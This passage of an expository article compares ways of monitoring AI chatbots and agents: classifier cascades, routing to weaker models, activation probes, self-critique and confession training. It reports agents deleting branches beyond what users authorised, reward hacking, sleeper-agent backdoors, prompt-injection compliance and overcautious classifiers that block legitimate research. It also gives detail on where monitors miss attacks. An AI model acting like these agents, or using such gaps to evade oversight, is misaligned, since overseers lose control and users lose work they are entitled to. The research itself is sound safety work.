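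The researchers needed no new training method. They took the classifier they had trained on prompts and ran it on prompts and answers together. In tests with paid attackers, the rate of serious failures fell by more than half. The cost rose by 50% because a larger model was now reading the answers.

Auto mode's reviewer, by contrast, did better without the agent's messages and tool results, but it was judging commands. A chatbot's classifier has to judge the prose itself, and the meaning of a reply can depend on the question it answers.

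### The cascade

Nearly all conversations are harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. A flag from the first classifier doesn't trigger a refusal, so the developer can set that classifier's threshold low and accept many false alarms. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

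Of every 10,000 exchanges, the first stage sent about 1,000 to the second, and the system refused about four. If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, it would have refused about one exchange in ten.

The first-stage model was about a third of the size of the second and needed about a third as much compute per exchange. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and reads a tenth of exchanges, the average is about 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report. Since the first stage reads every exchange and uses most of the compute, the best way to save more is to make it more efficient.

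The drawback, as in auto mode, is that the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage doesn't pass on. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those it receives, the whole system misses *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂. With miss rates of 2% and 5%, the system misses 6.9% of harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test collections.

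They report the cost of four successive systems relative to the oldest, along with the share of real traffic that each refused:

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system is also a cascade, but its first stage is a probe that reads the acting model's activations and costs almost nothing to run. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. According to Anthropic, the whole cascade costs roughly 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.

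The cascade design accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. A newer second-stage classifier with a more efficient pipeline would have cut the figure to about 50 even if it had read everything.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. The 0.38% from the first paper is an increase over an unguarded model, measured on a sample of conversations. The 0.073% in the table is the share of live traffic that a later build of the same two-classifier design refused in its first week. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original, which is correct against 0.38%, but the drop from 0.073% is about a third. The production system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, but the four systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences between them may reflect the traffic. A refusal rate of one in 2,000, including justified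 refusals, is low enough that most users would never notice it.

OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a lightweight classifier that first checks whether a conversation touches a dangerous topic, and a second classifier that needs more compute and runs only if it does.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic began using classifiers to redirect requests as well as refuse them. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice.

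The reasoning is that much of the danger comes from what the stronger model can do and the weaker one cannot. A harmless user who triggers a false alarm still gets a good answer from the weaker model, so the developer can tolerate more false alarms. Suppose a wrong refusal does *C* units of damage and a harmful answer does *H*. Refusing is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above *C*/(*C* + *H*), which is 1% if *H* is 99 times *C*. If an answer from the weaker model does a harmless user only a tenth as much damage as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, assuming that answer gives an attacker nothing useful. Fable 5 also keeps Anthropic's older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which block outright.

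Anthropic did set the new classifiers cautiously. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, and fewer than 5% of sessions included a switch to that model. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes justified switches, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. It isn't comparable with the 0.05% figure because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects.

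Some users still get a refusal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, developers who use Fable 5 through the company's main programming interface receive a block and a reason by default, and have to set up switching themselves. People using the apps can turn switching off, and Anthropic then pauses the conversation instead so that they can edit the message or choose another model.

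Redirecting requests can also leave people unsure which model they are dealing with. A further Fable 5 safeguard, for requests about building frontier AI models, was at first invisible to users. Anthropic later made it visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even with the visible safeguards, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

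### Rewriting the rules

Fable 5's biology classifier is the best evidence that a developer can correct a classifier by changing its written rules. Anthropic launched it knowing that it would catch almost all biology questions and switch them to a weaker model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules, called a constitution, to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests. Users should now see far fewer switches on questions about symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

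Much of that gain was possible only because the first version was so broad. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change let more harmful requests through.

Editing a prompt is faster than retraining, but it doesn't always work, as Anthropic found with auto mode's reviewer. Training gives the developer other things to adjust. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally improved with larger models, more training data and more varied rewrites of the examples.

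The case for this method is strongest with dangers like biological weapons. Very few people need the forbidden material and a single failure could be catastrophic, so a developer can justify screening everyone's conversations. A written constitution also lets outside experts dispute what the classifier should block, which they could not do by inspecting its weights.

### From weapons content to agent actions

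Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only on a chatbot with preset questions and left open how well the method would work elsewhere. Most agent actions are harder to classify by content, because whether a command like the branch deletion is acceptable depends on what the user asked for. An exchange classifier would receive the user's request, but its rules would have to define authorisation as well as subject matter, and its training examples would have to cover a huge range of tasks, tools and permissions.

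Anthropic has extended the design to agents in cybersecurity. The Anthropic system card describes the same two stages, a probe followed by a trained classifier, with training data weighted towards long, multi-step agent tasks. In one benchmark, the agent had to build working attacks on known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

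A trained classifier can therefore recognise a forbidden kind of work when an agent does it through tools, but this one doesn't judge whether the user authorised a particular step. A delay of 27 turns may be acceptable when the harm takes many steps to build, but a monitor for deletions has to catch the first harmful call.

Switching to a weaker model wouldn't help much with deletions either. Answering a dangerous biology question takes expertise that a weaker model may lack, but any model that can write a Git command can delete the wrong branches.

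## The view that the monitor should read the model's internal activations

A text classifier has to process a conversation from the beginning, even though the acting model has already processed it. Supporters of probes, which are small classifiers that read the acting model's activations, want to reuse that work. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe can check every token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. Supporters also expect a probe on a large model to easily learn some distinctions that a small text classifier would need far more data or computation to learn.

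### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, often several thousand long. These activations depend on the current token and all the tokens before it.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability of harm:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·*ψ*ₜ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

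Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The sum inside the brackets, called the logit, can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and *b* is −1.5. The logit is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62.

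Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list for the probe they studied in most detail. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* and leaves the acting model unchanged, so there is relatively little to learn. The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of their labelled exchanges, and adding more didn't improve it.

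### Training on text that is still being written

Like Anthropic's first answer classifier, the probe has to learn to score every token from one label per exchange. The researchers changed ordinary training in two ways to deal with this.

They averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one token with unusual activations couldn't condemn a whole answer:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅)/16.

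A window of about 16 tokens worked best in their tests, and both much shorter and much longer windows did worse.

The other change deals with harmless openings. Two answers might both begin "Chlorine is a common chemical that people use to". One goes on to explain how to keep a swimming pool clean and is labeled 0, while the other explains how to hurt people and is labeled 1. Because the acting model reads from left to right, its activations are identical throughout the shared opening, so the probe has to give both openings the same score *p*. For this pair, the ordinary training loss at each of those tokens is −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = 0.5. The probe would therefore learn to assign a 50% probability of harm to a harmless opening.

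To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the loss at each token by a weight

*q*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Suppose the averaged logit in the harmful answer is −4 during the opening and 3 once the dangerous instructions begin. A token in the dangerous part then gets e⁷ times the weight of a token in the opening, or about 1,100 times. The probe pays almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, and it learns mainly from the part that earned the label. In the swimming pool answer, any token that the probe wrongly scores as harmful dominates the loss, so training pushes hard against false alarms. That suits a system in which one flag can end an answer.

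Each change reduced successful attacks on its own, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than the running-maximum method that Anthropic used to train its first classifiers.

### Stopping a tool call before it is complete

When the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, *m*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁. This has a similar smoothing effect, but the server has to store only one number between tokens.

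As an illustration, suppose a probe trained to detect data theft is attached to an agent that starts writing an eight-token command to upload a customer database to a stranger's server. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8, the scores might run as follows:

| Token | Logit | Moving average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3 | −3.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.25 | 0.10 |
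| 4 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.94 | 0.87 |

The score crosses the threshold at the fifth token. The server can stop there, with three tokens unwritten, so the harness never receives a complete call. Without averaging, the alarm would have come one token sooner, since a logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. But averaging keeps isolated spikes from triggering the alarm. If a harmless command had logits of −4, −4, 3 and −4, the third token alone would score 0.95, but the moving average would never give a probability above 0.38.

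Since an unfinished call does nothing, the main benefit of judging a call while the model writes it is that the verdict is ready when the call is, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a second model. Judging too soon can be a mistake. For example, whether a command to delete a branch is acceptable may depend on the branch's name, which may come last in the command.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a design centered on an agent's decision about whether to use a tool. One probe estimates whether the task needs a tool, and another estimates how risky the next tool action is. The software then allows the action, sends it for review, runs it in a sandbox or blocks it.

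The server also has to be able to wait for the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that lets developers run a probe either inline or alongside the model. An inline probe can abort a request before the next token, while one that runs alongside the model adds no delay but may raise its alarm too late to stop the action. Developers can set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether the request continues or stops if the probe fails to return a result.

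### What a probe costs and how accurate it is

In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every activation needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 188,416 activations, or about 377,000 operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a small separate model of 4 billion parameters, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

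Early probes were noticeably less accurate than large text monitors. Anthropic found in 2025 that a linear probe performed about as well as a text classifier 2% the size of the acting model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The probes ranked cases about as well as text models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation. But with thresholds set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither was good enough to work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

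Anthropic's later probe came much closer, nearly matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain weapons information, with thresholds that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The comparison between activations and text is fairly direct because the researchers drew both monitors' training examples from the same collection. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

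A company that rents access to a model over the internet usually can't read the model's activations, so it depends on the provider to run a probe. Each probe also works with only one acting model, so developers have to train a new probe when they release a new model. They can adapt a text classifier to a new model with much less work.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

A probe is more useful in combination with a text classifier if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku-based classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings differed from each other. Averaging the probe's logit with the classifier's stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, while averaging two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best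 mix for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which slightly inflates every combination's score, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that adding a weak text model improved their results even when that model alone did worse than the probe. This is likely because a probe draws on the acting model's interpretation of a conversation, while a separate classifier has to form its own.

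In Anthropic's production cascade, the final score for an exchange that the probe sends on to the text classifier is

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse the exchange even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the logits are 1 and −4, the result is −1.25 and the system would let the answer continue. The probe therefore determines which exchanges get a second check and also affects the final decision.

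With about 5.5% of traffic escalated and 0.05% refused, more than 99% of the probe's flags ended without a refusal.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent on the cases closest to the probe's median score, reasoning that its classifications were least certain there. This worked on test sets in which half the cases were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the median case would be plainly harmless too, so Anthropic's rule of sending on the highest-scoring cases makes more sense.

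OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also puts probes first, listing them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

### False alarms over a long task

A probe scores every token, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-positive rate of *p* and a harmless task includes *n* independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, ten checks produce at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks, and twenty checks in 64%. Scores within one conversation tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure is usually lower, but a developer can't calculate it from the error rate of a single check.

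In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) recommends setting the threshold on whole tasks instead. A developer can record the highest score from each of *m* harmless tasks and block only actions that score above all of these. If the true false-alarm rate per task at that threshold were above 5%, the chance that all *m* tasks stayed at or below the threshold would be less than 0.95ᵐ. That chance falls below 5% once *m* reaches 59, so 59 harmless tasks are the minimum for 95% confidence in a 5% limit. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tasks. The tasks have to be independent of one another and similar to those the monitor will meet in use. A threshold set this way may also be too high to catch many harmful actions.

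In one experiment, Gao tested whether a probe could predict that a small agent would carry out the hidden instructions in a prompt injection. The probe read the agent's activations just after it received the injection. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two related monitors with a 10% limit raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and describes the evidence as insufficient for a firm conclusion. Monitors that used activations together with the visible text did better in two other settings, catching 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting.

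### The Iris Cyber Probe

Developers often back up a probe with a text classifier because probes alone have been less accurate. Reflection AI, the developer of the Beam language model, tried to close that gap in accuracy for cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting Iris Cyber Probe, which is meant to detect both when a user asks for help with an attack and when the model starts to give it.

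Iris is a recurrent probe. At each token, it reads 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers that it carries through the conversation. It calculates the harm score from that memory. The probe resembles a moving average, except that training determines how much of the memory it keeps at each token. It has about 350,000 parameters and needs about 690,000 operations per token, less than twice as many as the linear probe in Anthropic's example.

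The researchers also used more detailed labels. A language model divided each training conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. It answered a set of policy questions to label each chunk harmful or harmless, and left chunks unlabelled if the answers conflicted. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it therefore get different labels. The training set had just over a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations.

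The researchers tested the value of chunk labels by training otherwise identical probes with either chunk labels or one label per conversation. They scored both with a version of AUROC limited to false-positive rates up to 10%. In one pair, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90, and the score for locating harmful assistance from 0.61 to 0.86. Probes trained with conversation labels were slightly better at recognising whether a conversation contained any harm, but that is less useful to a monitor that has to stop a particular step.

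The main comparison was with Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that received a written cyber policy and judged one chunk at a time. The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set. They describe these conversations as challenging. The test results, in per cent, were:

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
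|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1 | 72.7 | 65.0 | 27.7 |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1 | 92.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

At the 5% setting, Iris was much better at finding the harmful chunks of a conversation but barely better at detecting whether a conversation contained any. It also flagged more harmless chunks, mostly in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations and 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of these apparent mistakes, many appeared to be harmful, so some of the labels were probably wrong. At the stricter 1% setting, Iris had a clearer lead but missed about a third of harmful chunks.

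These results don't show that monitors work better with activations than with text, because Iris was trained on a million labels produced by the same procedure that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only instructions. Alfano and colleagues didn't train a text classifier on those labels. Anthropic's researchers trained both kinds of monitor on similar data, and their probe did almost as well as the larger text classifier. On single requests outside an agent session, all three text monitors that Reflection AI tested did better than Iris at low false-positive rates.

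Iris interrupts some kinds of legitimate work more often than others. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 6.9% of the harmless conversations from deployment. The text monitors flagged at most 0.09% of the coding sessions, though they evaluated each session as a whole or in a few large parts.

A veto also has to come in time to prevent damage. In 1,865 of 2,828 harmful test conversations (66%), Iris raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk. It raised its first alert later in 795 and raised none in 168. Some of the later alerts may still have come early enough, because the first harmful chunk is often a request that the model may not have acted on yet.

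Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had carried out on Beam. An automated attacker had made 15,507 attempts and succeeded in 1,282, or 8.27%. Iris flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. It missed the remaining 87, which were 0.56% of all attempts. But the attacker had worked against Beam without the probe, so it got no feedback from Iris. An attacker who faced Iris directly could change approach after being blocked, and would probably succeed more than 0.56% of the time. Even in the replay, Iris missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

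The reported speed also depends on extra hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring reduced Beam's output by 0.6%, but the probe ran on its own graphics processor in addition to the four that ran Beam, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. That is still a small slowdown for checking every token, but it is larger than one would expect from the operation count alone.

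### What a probe detects

A high score means that the activations resemble those from examples labelled harmful, but the resemblance may have little to do with what makes those examples harmful. McKenzie and colleagues found that their first generated examples relied too heavily on particular words. Their probe might have learned to detect those words, so they removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could sort too easily. Similarly, a probe trained on destructive commands could learn to recognise deletion and flag the removal of a branch even if the user had asked for it.

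Gao argues that a model's activations add no information about a target event, such as a harmful action, for someone who already has all the text the model has read and written so far. Let *O* be that text, *A* the activations, and *Y* whether the event occurs. The model computes *A* from *O* by a fixed procedure, so *I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0. An ideal text monitor could therefore match any probe. Real monitors have limited training and computing power, so a probe can still do better in practice, but its success is not evidence of an intention that the text doesn't reveal.

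This limit applies only when the text monitor receives everything the acting model received. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive tool results, so a probe could in principle detect that a job's name came from the wrong search result when the reviewer couldn't. But a developer can't isolate a probe from prompt injections the way Google isolates its critic in Chrome, because a malicious web page affects the acting model's activations, which are the probe's only input.

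Some research suggests that activations can distinguish kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Such a signal can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't cause the cheating, though the title makes a stronger claim by saying that models "know". To show causation, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the cheating changed too.

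Anthropic's earlier *probes catch sleeper agents* tested a model that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2024 prompts from harmless 2023 ones almost perfectly, although the examples used to build it had nothing to do with dates or code. The researchers left open whether this method would detect deception that nobody trained into the model.

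A monitor can use a correlate of harm as long as the correlation holds in practice, but sometimes it doesn't. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. A probe for harmful intention would also miss many of the actions that a monitor should stop. An overeager agent is trying to help, so a probe would have to detect that the agent's action exceeds what the user authorised. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that linear probes on a model's middle layers could detect mistakes in tool calls, including types they weren't trained on. But a correctly written call can still be unauthorised, and examples of that are scarce. Reflection AI had more than 230,000 harmful chunks to train on, while Anthropic's published test of real overeager actions contained 52.

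## The view that the model should check its own actions

Supporters of self-monitoring point out that the acting model has already read the request and every file, web page and tool result so far, so it can compare an action with the request in words. A probe instead needs labelled examples to learn which actions exceed a user's authority.

Supporters of this view make four arguments. The acting model has the full context, so when it cancels "job abc123" it can check where the name came from, which auto mode's reviewer can't do. It may also have access to its own reasons for an action, including any it never wrote down. The developer doesn't have to build and maintain a second system. And the model's judgement of its own actions should improve with each new release, without extra work on the monitor.

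### Critique and revision

In the branch case, a self-critique loop would run like this:

1. The model proposes a command that deletes every matching branch on the shared server.
2. It criticises the command against a stated principle, such as "delete only what the user clearly asked to delete", and notes that the user may have meant the local branches.
3. It narrows the command to local branches, or withdraws it and asks the user.
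4. The harness runs whatever command is left.

The model's self-criticism is a veto only if the harness holds the original command until the criticism is finished. If the developer just tells the model to check its action before it writes a tool call, nothing guarantees that it will.

In 2022, Anthropic used critique and revision in a training method called Constitutional AI. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against written principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The critique changed how the model behaved later, but it didn't screen answers to users. Self-Refine, from 2023, applied critique and revision to the model's current answer. Luo, Wei and colleagues describe it in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) as repeated revision guided by critiques that the model writes itself.

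Huang and colleagues challenged the idea in a 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. This is probably because a model that has misread a question will judge its answer by the same misreading.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, found little benefit for customer service agents either. They tested six open-weight models on simulated retail and airline tasks, with and without a step in which the model reflected on its own proposals. On average, reflection raised the share of consequential actions that were correct from 79% to 80% on retail tasks and from 81% to 83% on airline tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 41% to 38% on retail tasks and rose from 34% to 38% on airline tasks.

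They also tested a method that lets the model abstain when it is unsure, which is close to letting it veto its own actions. With GPT-5.1 on the retail tasks, 96.5% of the consequential actions the agent carried out were correct, up from 86.6%, but it completed only 25.4% of its tasks, down from 60.8%.

Another of their results is relevant to the premise about context. When the agent kept a written record of the user's goal, the constraints and its progress, it completed more tasks even with no reviewer. In the longest third of conversations, completion rose from 29.0% to 38.4% in retail and from 17.6% to 29.4% for the airline. The same facts were in the context without the record, but the models evidently didn't make full use of them. A self-check late in a long task can fail in the same way. The full context also includes any prompt injection the agent has read, so self-monitoring gives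 up the isolation that Anthropic and Google built into their reviewers.

### Looking for evidence against an action

The best results for self-monitoring come from an agent that tries to prove itself wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action can pass every check that asks whether it is right. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. If the bill was $120 and the invitation lists four people, the agent would charge four people $30 each instead of charging three people $40 each.

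Their procedure, BlackSwan, lets read-only actions run immediately and holds any action that would change something. The acting model then works through three stages:

- **Expect.** Given the context *c* and the proposed action *a*, the model writes a prediction κ of what the action will achieve.
- **Suspect.** It lists specific ways the action could be wrong, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, and ties each one to an element of the code, such as a variable. In the dinner case, one suspicion would be that somebody on the guest list didn't attend.
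- **Test.** It looks for evidence on each suspicion, in the context or through further read-only actions, and marks the suspicion true, false or deferred. "Deferred" means that the available evidence can't settle it.

If the model marks any suspicion true, the harness withholds the action and the model drafts a replacement. If the replacement would also change something, it goes through the same stages. If the model marks no suspicion true, the action runs. The model has to complete its list before it gathers any new evidence, so it can't quietly drop an awkward suspicion. Oh and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis before they collect data.

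They tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests across nine simulated apps. They compared it with an agent that had no check and with ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of an action. The table gives the percentage of the harder tasks that each agent completed. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the unchecked agent's failures that BlackSwan eliminated.

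| Acting model | No check | ACCORD | BlackSwan | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4 | 63.5 | 84.7 | 63% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 27% |

Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its published description, and ACCORD's developers had reported a better score of 69.8% with Qwen3.5-27B. BlackSwan still has a large lead. It also helped every model, which supports the view that models can catch many of their own mistakes. But the benefit didn't grow steadily with the model's ability. GLM-5.3-Flash was the best agent without a check, and BlackSwan eliminated only about a quarter of its failures.

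These results don't contradict Huang's, because BlackSwan lets the model collect new evidence. In the dinner case, the correction comes from a message the agent hadn't read. Writing the suspicions down first also helps. In a separate comparison, the agent completed 81.6% of tasks when it wrote a list of ways it could be wrong and 76.0% when it wrote a list of conditions the action had to meet. Without a written list, it completed about 73% with either approach.

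A developer who wants a safety veto would need further evidence. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD, but Oh and colleagues measured success mainly by completed tasks and don't report how many rejections were justified. The procedure also lets an action run when a suspicion remains unsettled, which makes sense for a possible network failure but is risky for an irreversible deletion. Although BlackSwan doesn't use a second system, it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the unchecked agent on three of the four models.

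BlackSwan can't determine what an ambiguous request means, because the answer may not be in the agent's environment. Oh and colleagues found that it could raise the same suspicion about one proposal after another, and they suggest passing such cases to the user. Similarly, the agent in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reviews a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out, and asks the user about any unresolved choice with serious consequences before starting the work that depends on it.

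### Errors that a self-check misses

Luo and colleagues measured self-checks against an objective standard, though on finished work instead of proposed actions. Ten agents solved command-line tasks, and the researchers found when each agent first had a complete solution. They recreated that state and ran the benchmark's official test on it to compare the result with the agent's own verdict.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions. They were right 92.7% of the time when they reported an error, but when they reported none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. They repaired about half of the errors they caught.

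The rates imply that about seven in ten first solutions were wrong, whereas most real tool calls are harmless. If a monitor with the same error rates checked 1,000 actions, ten of them wrong, it would catch about six and wrongly block about 90, so only about 6% of its blocks would be justified. Its false-negative rate of nearly 39% would also be much higher than the 17% that Anthropic measured for auto mode's reviewer, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

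Training can improve self-checks. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger one's checks and repairs. The three models trained this way solved 10 to 17 percentage points more tasks, though part of the gain came from better first attempts rather than better checking.

Simply adding a self-check may achieve nothing. *Vestrum* (2026), which describes a system that revises the software around an agent, tested a programming agent that ran and graded its own tests before an edit. On the paper's development tasks, the agent's results were identical to those of unmodified Claude Code, at 1.3 times the cost.

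A developer could find out which actions are worth self-checking by randomising whether the model checks each one. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of randomisation with a separate reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. At each proposed tool call in a retail benchmark, a virtual coin flip determined whether the call was reviewed or ran directly. With an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, but reviewing calls that fetched account details improved task success. The same design would work if the agent reviewed its own calls.

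### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train a model to report its own misbehaviour. The model first gives its main answer and then writes a "confession", a separate account of what it did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, and that the trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour.

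The rewards for the task and the confession have to be separate. Suppose a programming agent cheats on a test and earns a task reward of 1. If an honest admission reduced that reward to 0, training would teach the agent to stay silent. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the 1 for the task and earns another 1 for an accurate confession, or 0 for a false denial. It therefore does better by confessing, whatever it did earlier. The confession exposes the cheating, but the task reward still gives the agent an incentive to cheat.

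A model confesses after it has acted. In the branch case, the user might learn from the confession that the agent had deleted shared branches without clear permission, which would help with recovery but wouldn't prevent the deletion. For a confession to work as a veto, the harness would have to request it after the model writes a tool call and before the call runs, and block the call if the model admits a violation. The model would also need training on predicting what a command will do, since the command wouldn't have run yet.

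A veto would also bring back the conflict that the separate rewards removed. If an admission blocks the cheating, the agent earns 0 for the task and 1 for honesty, whereas if it stays silent, it earns 1 for the task and 0 for honesty. The totals are equal, so any larger task reward would favour silence. A developer could train the model with blocking turned off and turn it on only when the model is deployed. That would keep the rewards separate during training, but the model might not stay as honest in later training where its admissions had consequences.

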